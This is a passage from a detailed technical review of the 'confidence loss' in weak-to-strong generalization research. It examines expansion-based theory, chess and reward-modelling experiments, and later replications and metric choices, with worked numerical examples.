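To state this precisely, take all the examples of one true class. Let G be those that the supervisor labels correctly, and B those that it labels wrongly. B makes up a share e of the class, which is less than half. Each example x has a neighbourhood N(x) of similar inputs, such as paraphrases, and N(U) contains all the neighbours of the examples in a set U. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if every relevant set U within G that makes up more than a share q of G also satisfies

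P(N(U) | B) > c · P(U | G)

The left side is the share of mislabelled examples that have a neighbour in U. Here U is any set of examples that some possible student answers correctly while giving all their neighbours the same answer. For example, if c = 0.8 and such a set covers 90% of G, its neighbours include more than 72% of B. The student therefore answers those correctly too, despite their labels.

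Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the student's error. If the student gives every example in the class the same answer as all its neighbours, the bound is

student's error ≤ d + e(1 − 3c/2)

where d is the share of the class on which the student disagrees with the weak labels. The theorem also requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2e) and d to be at most (1 − e + 3ce)/4. If the student treats some examples differently from their neighbours, their share times 2e/(1 − 2e) is added to the bound.

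If a supervisor is wrong on 20% of the class, c = 0.8, and the student disagrees with 18% of the labels, the bound is 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.14, which guarantees that the student does better than its supervisor. With c = 0.3, the bound rises to 0.29 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

The test of the theory used film reviews with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule. The student was a linear classifier on pretrained sentence embeddings, and the neighbours were paraphrases from language models.

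| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper bound on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's worst error in five runs | 4% | 35% |

The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. In line with them, the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. This is only one small task, and the search for the worst-case c was approximate, but it shows that the same student can correct a supervisor's errors on one class and not on the other.

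The student in this test used ordinary training. The confidence loss does not make a student treat similar inputs alike, so that tendency has to come from pretraining. The loss can help the student keep an answer it has already carried over from correctly labelled examples to a mislabelled one, by reducing the pressure to learn the wrong label as an exception.

### Self-training can reinforce a misleading feature

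*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) studies training on a model's predictions with an added penalty for giving neighbouring inputs different answers. Under an expansion assumption, it proves that the model can become highly accurate on the true classes. Burns and colleagues cite this work in support of the idea behind the confidence loss, but their loss has no such penalty, and adding one didn't help their student models.

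*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* examines a model that relies on a misleading feature. In its digit experiment, colour matched the class in 95% of the labelled training images but was unrelated to it in the new images. Self-training raised accuracy on the new images from 82% to 91%. When colour matched the class in 97% of the labelled images, accuracy started at 72% and self-training lowered it to 67%.

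A loss that penalizes uncertainty rewards any feature that moves predictions away from 0.5. If a classifier makes little use of a digit's shape, relying more on colour makes its predictions more confident, even though colour carries no information about the class. Penalizing uncertainty helps only if the classifier already relies enough on the right feature.

The proof assumes that the misleading feature is unrelated to the true class in the self-training data. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's labels also remain in the target, so the loss still rewards relying on whatever misled the supervisor. Self-training can still help under these conditions. In a test on face photographs, the researchers kept the original labelled images in the loss, where hair colour perfectly matched the label, and accuracy on new photographs rose from 81% to 88%. However, the new photographs had no misleading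 labels, whereas a strong student's training examples do.

### Theory that names the confidence loss

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives a theoretical argument for the confidence loss itself. Write p for the student's predictions, w for the supervisor's and y for the true classes. Averaged over inputs and training runs,

CE(y, p) ≤ CE(y, w) − RCE(w, p) + H(p) + ε

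Here CE(y, p) is the student's cross-entropy against the truth, RCE(w, p) is −Σ p log w summed over the classes, and H(p) is the entropy of the student's predictions. Lower entropy reduces the right-hand side, so the paper concludes that confident predictions make it easier for the student to outperform the supervisor. It cites the confidence loss as a method that encourages such predictions.

The conclusion holds only if the other terms stay the same. A student that confidently repeats the supervisor's mistakes also has low entropy. The remainder ε depends partly on how far the student is from the truth, so it can grow when the student becomes confidently wrong. The inequality gives a reason to expect that confidence can help, but it doesn't give a reason to expect that rewarding confidence will improve accuracy.

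A more pessimistic result comes from Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They consider predicting a number rather than a class, with training that fits weak labels while staying close to the original strong model. If α is the share of influence that the strong model keeps, their lower bound on the expected error can be written as

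(1 − α)² · E_w + α² · E_s + α(1 − α) · k

E_w and E_s are the squared biases of the weak labels and the strong model, and k is never negative. If both biases equal 1, an even mix leaves an error of at least 0.5. No choice of α removes the error when both sources are biased.

Classification tolerates more error, because the target only has to give the correct class a probability above one half. If the weak label gives the wrong class 0.7 and the student gives the correct class a high probability, a weighted average of the two can still pick the correct class. But no weighted average can correct an example that the supervisor and the student both get wrong.

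### Which assumptions hold?

The theories cover different training methods, and none of them proves that the confidence loss works on language tasks. The table shows how far their main assumptions apply to that loss.

| Assumption | Does it hold for the confidence loss? |
|---|---|
| The model trains on its own hard predictions | Mostly, though the moving threshold sometimes changes the class |
| The classes are balanced | Yes in the 2023 language tasks, because the researchers balanced them |
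| The model starts out reasonably accurate | Plausible for large students, but less so early in finetuning or on tasks with inverse scaling |
| The model gives similar inputs the same answer | Not enforced by the loss, so it depends on pretraining |
| Mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours | Depends on the supervisor and the dataset |
| Label errors are independent of the input | No |

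The loss provides the hard predictions and the balance, but these matter less than the next three assumptions, which depend on the student, the supervisor and the data. This would explain why the same loss can recover nearly the whole performance gap on one dataset and do little on another.

### How the loss reinforces a learned error

Suppose a supervisor misclassifies sentences with double negatives, and gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 for one whose true class is 0. Whether the loss corrects this error depends on what the student has learned by the time the mixing weight passes one half, when the supervisor's label can no longer directly override the student's prediction.

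| | Student not yet misled | Student already misled |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 at that point | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Hardened prediction | 0 | 1 |
| Final target at a mixing weight of 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.975 |
| Final target with naive finetuning | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The student at 0.40 keeps the right answer, which naive finetuning would eventually have reversed. The student at 0.60 ends up assigning the mistake a higher probability than its supervisor does. Naive finetuning also gets this example wrong, but the student's cross-entropy against the true class rises from 2.30 with naive finetuning to 3.69 with the confidence loss. Its confidence also becomes less useful for detecting errors, because the copied mistake now looks like one of its most reliable answers.

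In a real network, related sentences influence one another. If the supervisor mislabels only three in ten double negatives, a student that treats these sentences alike will probably learn the right answer from the other seven, and the loss then helps it resist the three wrong labels. If the supervisor mislabels all of them, no neighbouring sentence has a correct label, and only the student's pretraining can prevent it from learning the mistake. Lang and colleagues describe the same dependence on neighbours.

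The outcome of the warm-up therefore depends on whether the student learns the task faster than it learns the supervisor's errors. Students learned length-based errors much faster than a real supervisor's errors, and an answer in the prompt is even easier to copy. The loss should do worst on the errors that students learn fastest, which fits its near-total failure in the prompt test. Varying the warm-up for each type of error would test this directly.

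Another option is to have the strong model relabel the data before finetuning it. Somerstep and colleagues put some weakly labelled examples in a prompt, have the original strong model relabel the rest, and finetune on the new labels. The supervisor's errors haven't changed the original model's weights, but the examples in the prompt can still mislead it, as they did in the 2023 prompting tests.

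## Why was no comparable gain shown for chess or reward modelling?

Burns and colleagues published no accuracy results for the confidence loss on chess or reward modelling, so their paper doesn't show that it failed there. The loss as written doesn't suit chess, where the answer is one move among many. It is easy to apply to reward modelling, but the students' own judgements on that task were probably too close to guesswork for the loss to help much.

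### What the 2023 paper reported

All the accuracy and PGR curves for the loss come from the 22 language tasks. A summary chart shows the best method for each kind of task: the confidence loss for language, bootstrapping through intermediate models for chess, and generative finetuning (extra training on the text of the answers) for reward modelling. The chart doesn't show whether the researchers tried the loss on chess or reward modelling. If they did, it wasn't the best method for either. They warn that none of their methods works consistently in all settings, but that could refer to the language tasks on which the loss did harm.

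Similarly, in the conference version, Burns and colleagues plot student-supervisor agreement on language tasks with and without the loss, but on reward modelling they plot it only for naive finetuning.

| Method | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Large gain when the models are far apart | No result reported | No result reported |
| Bootstrapping through intermediate models | Small improvement | Clear improvement | No improvement |
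| Generative finetuning | No result reported | No result reported | PGR up by 10 to 20 points |
| Filtering by supervisor confidence | Helped only with very inaccurate labels | Same as language | No result reported |

The researchers reported that intermediate models failed on reward modelling, so they were willing to publish negative results of this kind. They reported no such failure for the confidence loss.

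EleutherAI later wrote that the loss was effective for language tasks "but not chess". It was summarising the 2023 paper, and its own experiments used only language datasets, so the remark isn't independent evidence of a failure on chess.

### How the chess experiment worked

The puzzles came from Lichess, an online chess site. Each model read the moves leading to a position and had to write the best next move. The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with their true solutions, then labelled another 50,000 with its single most likely move for each. Students trained on those labels for five passes without early stopping. Burns and colleagues then tested them on 5,000 more puzzles.

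On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without finetuning. The models were already good at the puzzles before finetuning because their pretraining data included games in the same format.

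### What a hard-bootstrapped chess target would look like

A weak label in chess is a move with no probability attached. The natural version of hard bootstrapping would divide the target between that move and the student's own most likely move. For each possible move m,

y(m) = (1 − α) · [m is the supervisor's move] + α · [m is the student's top move]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

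In one of the easier puzzles, the solution is Qxc1+, a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate. Suppose the supervisor retreats the queen with Qb7, while the student gives Qxc1+ a probability of 0.40 and Qb7 a probability of 0.25. Naive finetuning would push the probability of Qb7 towards 1. With the confidence loss at a mixing weight of 0.75, the target is 0.75 for Qxc1+ and 0.25 for Qb7, so the student becomes more confident in the right move.

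This version leaves out the adaptive threshold, which Burns and colleagues consider practical only with few classes. But Reed and colleagues' rule for ten-digit classification took the top class without any balancing. So the mismatch rules out the 2023 loss as written, but not hard bootstrapping in general.

Hardening would be riskier in chess than in a two-class task. With two classes, the top class has a probability of at least 0.5. A chess position often has 30 or more legal moves, so the student's top move might have a probability of only 0.15. If that probability is well calibrated, such a move is wrong 85% of the time, but hardening would still give it three quarters of the weight in the training target.

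In chess, the loss would also lack information about the supervisor's uncertainty, because the researchers kept only the supervisor's top move and discarded its probability. Every label therefore counts as certain, whereas on the language tasks the student's answer easily outweighs a low-confidence weak label.

The confidence loss is also harder to implement for chess, because language models write a move as one or more tokens (short pieces of text), and standard training predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the label. Once the label has begun to spell out Qb7, the student's next prediction is a continuation of Qb7, even if the student would have chosen a different move. To mix in the student's own choice, the training program would have to let the student write out its move first and then use that move as a second label.

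### Would it have helped in chess?

To be useful, the loss would have to beat both naive finetuning and the untouched model. The students that ended up worse than their untouched versions look like good candidates for it, because finetuning on weak labels had removed some of their existing ability, and a high mixing weight would probably have protected that ability. But if the loss only matched the untouched model, skipping the finetuning would give the same result.

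The pretraining data are a reason for doubt, because they contain the moves that people rated 1800 or higher played, whereas the solution to a puzzle is the best move. A student's confident answer may therefore be a good prediction of what a decent player would do, and the loss would reinforce that answer even when a decent player would miss the solution.

Another experiment suggests that hard puzzles would remain difficult even without label errors. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. These models beat the same models without this training on average, but did about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. A weak supervisor is presumably right mostly on easy puzzles. If so, even a loss that stopped the student from copying any of the supervisor's mistakes might not improve it on hard ones.

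### Why intermediate models helped

Burns and colleagues built the chain of models by placing two intermediate sizes between the supervisor and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it levelled off with naive finetuning.

Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If one big step recovers 5% of the gap, the largest student reaches 23%. If each of three small steps recovers 40% of its gap, the students reach 28%, 41% and 56%.

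The researchers conjecture that the chain helped in chess because PGR there was much higher for small gaps than for large ones. They suggest that it did little on language and reward modelling because PGR on those tasks was roughly constant or rose with the gap.

That explanation is incomplete. Even if PGR were the same for every gap, the last student in a chain would learn from better labels than the original supervisor's, so it should still outperform a student trained directly by that supervisor. In an invented reward-modelling example, the supervisor scores 62%, the students' ceilings are 65%, 68% and 71%, and PGR is always 10%. The direct student reaches 62.9%, and the chain reaches 63.7%. Preliminary experiments could easily miss a difference that small. Errors passed down a chain may also be harder to remove than those of a new supervisor with the same accuracy.

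*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) later found only modest gains from a plain chain of Qwen3 models on Lichess chess puzzles. The chain started with a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor that solved 6.9% of the puzzles.

| Student | Labels from the 0.6B model | Labels passed up a chain | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.0% | 30.1% | 36.2% |
| 8B | 33.7% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
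| 14B | 38.1% | 39.1% | 40.0% |

The chain could add little in chess because the 14B student recovered about 94% of the performance gap with plain weak labels. The difference from the 2023 results may be partly due to the size gap between the models, which was much smaller than the largest gaps in 2023. Another possible reason is that none of these models could solve any puzzles in the required format before finetuning, so the weak labels had no existing skill to damage.

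Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test the confidence loss, but they found that when their method kept a supervisor's move that the dataset marked as wrong, a chess engine often rated the move higher than the official solution. A student that departs from its label may also have chosen a good move other than the official solution, and an exact-match score counts such a move as an error.

### How the loss fits reward modelling

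A reward model gives each answer a score M(d, c), where d is the conversation and c is the answer. For a pair of answers, the probability that the second is better depends only on the difference between the two scores:

f = σ(M(d, c₂) − M(d, c₁))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The weak label w is the same quantity computed from the supervisor's scores. Burns and colleagues used the private comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models, and trained students for one pass with 220 comparisons per batch.

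Since f and w are both two-class probabilities, the confidence loss needs no change. The adaptive threshold is largely unnecessary, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 should be enough. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged, and swapping the two answers turns f into 1 − f. The student therefore can't learn to favour whichever answer comes second, which rules out the one-sided collapse that the adaptive threshold is meant to prevent. Using the median as the threshold would also do little harm. In a batch of 220 it would mislabel about 2.7% of a perfect student's predictions, compared with 7% in a batch of 32.

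The student could still become confident for a bad reason, for example by giving longer answers ever higher scores.

### When near-chance predictions become firm targets

Naive finetuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap on reward modelling, and almost never more than 20%, even when the models were close in size. The plot of accuracy covers only 60% to 72%, so 10% of the gap is at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

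A student that is only one point more accurate than its supervisor can't be right much more often than the supervisor when they disagree. If they disagree on 15% of pairs, the student is right on only about 53% of those. The 15% is a guess, but any plausible figure gives a similar answer. The confidence loss works by favouring the student in such disagreements, which here would be only slightly better than choosing at random.

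Hardening makes matters worse, because it turns slight preferences into firm ones. Take a pair with a weak label of 0.40 and a mixing weight of 0.75:

| Student's probability | Hardened prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.85 |

A change of 0.04 in the student's prediction changes the target by 0.75. If predictions of 0.52 are right 52% of the time, nearly half of the resulting targets push the student in the wrong direction, and these push as strongly as the correct ones.

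Random pushes would mostly cancel out, but a poorly trained reward model's errors are unlikely to be random. If it scores longer answers slightly higher, its hardened predictions will favour the longer answer in most pairs where it is unsure, and the loss will strengthen that bias. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has published the accuracy of a reward model's hardened predictions during training with the loss.

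### How much overfitting was there to prevent?

Students also overfitted to weak labels on reward modelling, but stopping training at the best point raised PGR by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 on the language tasks. So a method that only prevented students from copying weak labels late in training could have raised reward-modelling PGR from about 10% to only about 15%.

The confidence loss may do more than keep students near their highest accuracy, however. On language tasks with the largest gap, it raised PGR by far more than better stopping did, so it must also have raised the highest accuracy that students reached. The 5-point figure is evidence that late copying wasn't the main problem on reward modelling, not an upper limit on what the loss could gain.

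### What generative finetuning suggests

The method that worked best on reward modelling was an extra finetuning step that left the labels and the loss unchanged. Before training the student on preferences, Burns and colleagues finetuned it to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, good and bad, without the human rankings. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. PGR also improved when both the student and the supervisor had the extra training.

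In the conference version, Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not naturally represent which of two answers people would prefer. The models' pretraining data probably included many questions like those in the language tasks, but fewer direct comparisons of chatbot answers. If the student doesn't clearly represent which answer is better, its confident predictions aren't very reliable, and a loss that reinforces them helps little.

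The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Some of the answers came from humans or stronger models, so the extra training may have taught the student something new about good answers. The researchers list why language tasks and reward modelling differ as an open question.

Combining generative finetuning with true-label stopping gave a PGR of about 30% to 40%. Generative finetuning alone would raise the usual 10% to between 20% and 30%, so stopping at the best point added roughly another 10 points, about twice as much as it added without generative finetuning. Copying mistakes apparently hurt the student more once it represented the task better. The confidence loss might therefore work better after generative finetuning than before it, though nobody has reported trying this.

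People often disagree about which answer is better. This noise in the human judgements could also have lowered PGR, but only if it fell mainly on the pairs where a strong model's judgement differs from a weak one's. If noise flips every test label with the same probability r, an accuracy of a becomes r + (1 − 2r)a. The accuracies of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling then all move towards 50% in the same proportion, which leaves PGR unchanged. Evenly spread noise can therefore explain why the accuracies were so close together, but not why PGR was low.

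### Later tests on preference data

Several later papers tried the confidence loss on public preference data, with much smaller gaps between supervisor and student. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with naive finetuning on six datasets about helpful or harmless answers. The supervisors had 1 billion or 1.7 billion parameters, and the students 8 billion. Students trained with either method could do well on new examples from their training dataset, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other datasets of the same kind.

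This test can't show whether the loss would help across a large gap between supervisor and ceiling. In one case the PGR was 1537.5%, meaning that the difference between student and supervisor was more than 15 times that between ceiling and supervisor. With a gap that narrow, there was almost nothing to recover, and PGR is a poor measure of how good the method was.

Le and colleagues offer a different explanation, also based on the student's internal representations. They argue that finetuning on weak labels pulls the student away from broadly useful features it learned in pretraining. Their method penalises such changes and was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons. In 2023, further training on the conversations helped, which suggests that the base models lacked something. One of the two model families in the 2026 test had already learned to follow instructions, so those models may have had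 more useful features to preserve.

The slight improvement in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* came from GPT-2 models on harmlessness preferences. The mixing weight was only 0.2 because small batches made the confidence loss unstable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* also included the loss in its preference experiments, with 16 comparisons per batch. If the implementation copied the 2023 median threshold, it would mislabel about 10% of a perfect student's predictions at that batch size, which would add a lot of noise.

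Wen and colleagues reported a high PGR on chat preferences for their AI-designed method, which, unlike the confidence loss, estimated how reliable each label was. This is the most encouraging result for the general idea. It suggests that the student's judgement can be useful on preference data if it is used selectively, though the method showed no clear gain on a production-scale model.

### Weighting by the supervisor's confidence

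Some recent preference training uses the weak model's confidence instead of the student's. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, introduced a method called CW-PO, which gives each pair of answers a weight of

C = 2(w − 0.5)

where w is the weak model's probability for the answer it prefers. A pair with w = 0.5 has no influence on training, and one with w = 0.9 has a weight of 0.8. The student's usual loss on the pair is multiplied by this weight.

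The method was tested mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to produce preferred answers without a separate reward model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 students on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The score is how often an independent reward model rates the trained student's answer above the answer the same student gave before preference training.

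| Student | Weak labels, equal weights | Weak labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.8% | 63.3% |
| 3B | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 7B | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| 14B | 81.4% | 80.6% |

The benefit disappeared for the largest student, whereas the confidence loss helped the largest students most. However, students from another model family showed no such decline on the same data, and each figure comes from a single run. Uzunoğlu and colleagues saw a similar decline in chess. Keeping only the puzzles on which the supervisor was most confident raised a 4B student's score from 27.0% to 36.9% but slightly lowered a 14B student's score.

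Part of the gain from CW-PO may come from information that Burns and colleagues' soft labels already contained. With a weighted hard label, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is (2w − 1)(f − 1). When f is 0.5, this equals 0.5 − w, the same gradient as naive finetuning on the soft label w. Later in training, the soft-label gradient falls to zero at f = w, while training on the weighted hard label keeps moving f towards 1.

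The accuracy of the labels may matter too. In 2023, filtering by supervisor confidence stopped helping once labels were 70% to 80% accurate. The weak models that Afzali and colleagues used were 63% to 69% accurate, so such methods may suit preference data because the weak labels are so poor. But CW-PO can only reduce a label's influence and never trains the student towards the opposite answer, so its success isn't evidence that the confidence loss would work on the same data.

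### Experiments that would decide between the explanations

| Possible explanation | Basis | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The balancing step doesn't suit tasks with many possible answers | Statement by Burns and colleagues | Train chess students on a mixture of the supervisor's move and their own top move, without balancing, and compare them with untouched models |
| Base models represent preferences poorly | Suggestion by Burns and colleagues, with indirect support from generative finetuning | Train reward models with and without the loss, both before and after generative finetuning |
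| Near-chance predictions make noisy targets | Inference | Mix in the student's prediction only when its confidence is above a cut-off, such as 0.8 |
| Reward models had little late copying to prevent | Inference from the 2023 stopping results | Compare the best and final accuracy of reward models trained with the loss |
| The later tests used models too similar in ability | Inference from the narrow gaps that Le and colleagues found | Repeat their comparison with a much weaker supervisor |

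Comparing the loss's effect before and after generative finetuning would be the most informative test. If the loss helped only after finetuning, the likely obstacle would be poor representation of the task. If it helped equally in both cases, the missing result in 2023 would reflect the researchers' choice of which experiments to publish more than any difficulty with reward modelling.

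## Have later experiments reproduced the gain, and does it have side effects?

Later studies have mostly reproduced the direction of the gain on classification tasks, but not its size. The confidence loss typically raised accuracy by a point or two, and the supervisors and students were much closer in ability than the smallest 2023 supervisor and GPT-4. Results on preference data are mixed, and in one test of text generation the loss usually made the output worse. A likely side effect is that the loss makes students more confident even when it doesn't make them more accurate.

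### EleutherAI's replication

In 2024, EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, including those from the 2023 study. Even the supervisor scored almost perfectly on four of them, which left 21 where the training method could make a difference. Students outperformed their supervisor on all 21.

The students trained for three passes over the data with low-rank updates, and EleutherAI chose the stopping point by how well the students' predictions matched weak labels on held-out examples. The mixing weight was 0.5. The code processed one example at a time, so a threshold computed from the current batch would have been useless. EleutherAI instead used the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions. The post describes no warm-up for the mixing weight. If the code had none either, low-confidence weak labels couldn't directly override the student's answers even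 at the first step, when those answers were little better than guesses.

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI ran two one-sided tests on the paired results. A t-test of whether the average difference is above zero gave p = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the sign and rank of each difference, gave p = .079. Both values are above the usual .05 cut-off, and EleutherAI calls the evidence weak.

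Counting only wins gives a more favourable result. If the loss were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, it would win on 16 or more of the 21 only 1.3% of the time. The Wilcoxon test is less favourable because it also takes into account the size of the differences. The loss usually helped a little, but on the five datasets where it did worse, the difference tended to be larger. When the differences are ranked from smallest to largest, those five must have an average rank of about 15 out of 21 to produce the Wilcoxon p-value of .079, compared with about 10 for the 16 wins.

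EleutherAI also tried the entropy penalty and a "confidence-window" loss, which is plain cross-entropy that skips examples on which the student is already confident. The loss skips an example if the student's probability is further from 0.5 than a cut-off, which EleutherAI set to the median confidence of the weak labels. With a cut-off of 0.3, it skips an example if the student's probability is 0.95 but uses it if the probability is 0.70. Skipping these examples protects the student's confident answers from wrong labels without reinforcing those answers. Neither loss was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

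Of all the methods EleutherAI tried, only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. Two others also relied on the student. EleutherAI had a trained student relabel its own training set, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process once, but performance didn't consistently improve. It also fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and dropped the 10% of examples where the classifiers disagreed most with the weak labels. This did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

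EleutherAI argues that its two models were too close in size for a large effect. It assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training data grow in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Llama 3 8B would then have about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and about 250 times its supervisor's. The confidence loss made little difference at roughly those positions on the 2023 chart, so the original results would predict a small gain. The conversion is crude because small open models often train on far more text per parameter than this rule assumes. But even a large error would leave the compute ratio between the two models far below the ten-million-fold ratio in the headline result.

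### What the choice of metric hides

The 2023 study measured accuracy, whereas EleutherAI measured ROC AUC, the probability that the student scores a randomly chosen class-1 example higher than a randomly chosen class-0 example. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off.

Pure sharpening can make a student much more confident without changing either metric. For example, doubling every logit turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.84 and one of 0.30 into 0.16, but the predictions keep the same order and each stays on the same side of 0.5.

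The metrics differ when all the scores shift in one direction. Suppose a student gives these probabilities of class 1:

| True class | Original probabilities | After subtracting 0.5 from each logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.43, 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.53, 0.59, 0.71, 0.85 |

The ranking is perfect in both columns, so both AUCs are 1. Accuracy rises from 75% to 100% because two class-0 examples move below 0.5. The median threshold encourages this kind of shift. The original median is 0.625, so the loss would push 0.55 and 0.60 down and 0.65 up.

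Part of the 2023 gain could therefore come from better-centred predictions, which AUC would not measure. This part of the median gain is probably small, since Burns and colleagues found that balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets. Scoring the same students with both metrics would show how much it contributes.

### Which loss did later studies test?

Several later studies use the name "confidence loss" for different training methods. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, kept the warm-up but took the student's more likely class as its answer, without a moving threshold. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, didn't convert the student's predictions to hard labels.

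| Study | Student's part of the target | Mixing weight | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 1 above the median of the last 32 predictions, 0 below | 0.5 | None described |
| Cui and colleagues | Top class | Rises to an unstated maximum | Linear |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 1 above a threshold, with no rule given for setting it | Fixed, usually 0.5 | None described |
| *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* | 1 above a threshold, with no rule given for setting it | 0.2 | None described |
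| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | 1 for half of each batch | Maximum of 0.5 or 0.75 | First 20%, 50% or 100% of training |
| Cao and colleagues | Unhardened probabilities (an entropy penalty) | Varies with the two losses | First 10% of training |

Two of these descriptions may not match the code that was run. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* builds on OpenAI's released code and its default settings, so its students may have been trained with the code's threshold and warm-up, even though the paper's formula includes neither.

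The formula in the Bregman paper's appendix applies the warm-up to the wrong term. The weight that rises from zero is on the weak label, so the student would start by training only on its own predictions, which would be arbitrary because its output layer is randomly initialized. The researchers may have swapped the two weights when they wrote the appendix. If the code also swaps them, the paper tested nearly the reverse of the 2023 schedule.

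### Results on classification tasks

The clearest support comes from Cui and colleagues. Five supervisors with about 1 billion parameters each labelled science questions for Qwen-7B, and each result is an average over three runs. The confidence loss helped with all five:

| Supervisor | Accuracy, naive finetuning | Accuracy, confidence loss | PGR, naive finetuning | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
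| GPT2-Large | 80.8% | 82.8% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| OPT-1.3B | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 77.5% | 79.3% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 82.3% | 84.3% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| TinyLlama | 83.2% | 83.8% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Without the adaptive threshold, the loss is strict hard bootstrapping plus a warm-up. This version still raises accuracy by an average of about 2 points, or PGR by 11 points. So the loss can help this way on balanced two-class data, and it is hard to attribute the gain to the re-centring that a median threshold provides.

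On CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions about short passages, the gain depended heavily on the supervisor. GPT2-Large and OPT-1.3B were both 64.2% accurate, and Pythia-1.4B was 65.4% accurate. The confidence loss changed the student's accuracy by −0.1 points with GPT2-Large as supervisor, +1.7 with OPT-1.3B and +4.6 with Pythia-1.4B. Evidently, some supervisors' mistakes are much easier for the student to correct than others', even when their error rates are almost the same.

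Cui and colleagues also trained students on several supervisors at once. In their Bayesian method, the student predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single probability, and training fits this distribution to all the supervisors' labels. With five supervisors on the science questions, adding the confidence loss raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%, a larger gain than with any single supervisor. The supervisors agreed only about 75% of the time, so their combined errors were probably less systematic, which would make them easier for the student to correct.

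*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports less consistent results, with Qwen-14B as the student and GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as the supervisors. The table shows PGR in percent for naive finetuning, the confidence loss, the product loss from the 2023 paper, and the loss from *Vision Superalignment*, which weights each example separately.

| Supervisor and task | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Product loss | Separate weights |
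|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 46.0 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2, yes/no reading questions | 3.9 | −10.8 | −15.6 | −8.3 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, science questions | 44.8 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, yes/no reading questions | 17.6 | 32.9 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 9.4 |

The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in four of the six cases and raised the average PGR from 26% to 32%. If GPT-2 is the smallest version, it is roughly a hundredth of the student's size, which makes this the widest gap between supervisor and student in these comparisons. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the changes were +15, −15 and +6 points, so a wider gap didn't reliably bring a larger gain.

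The negative result is on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage. The GPT-2 supervisor answered 64.9% of the test questions correctly, and the naively finetuned student did barely better at 65.9%. Adding the confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers, lowered its accuracy to 62.2%, although the student could reach 89.9% when trained on true labels. With the better supervisor, the student beat its supervisor by about 2 points after naive finetuning and by nearly 4 with the confidence loss. These results fit the idea that the loss amplifies whatever the student has learned by the end of the warm-up, good or bad.

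The product loss did about as well as the confidence loss here, with an average PGR of 33%. This is surprising because it did clearly worse in the 2023 team's early tests. The product loss never trains the student away from a label, so these results weaken the case that students need to override their labels outright, but six single figures are too few to be conclusive.

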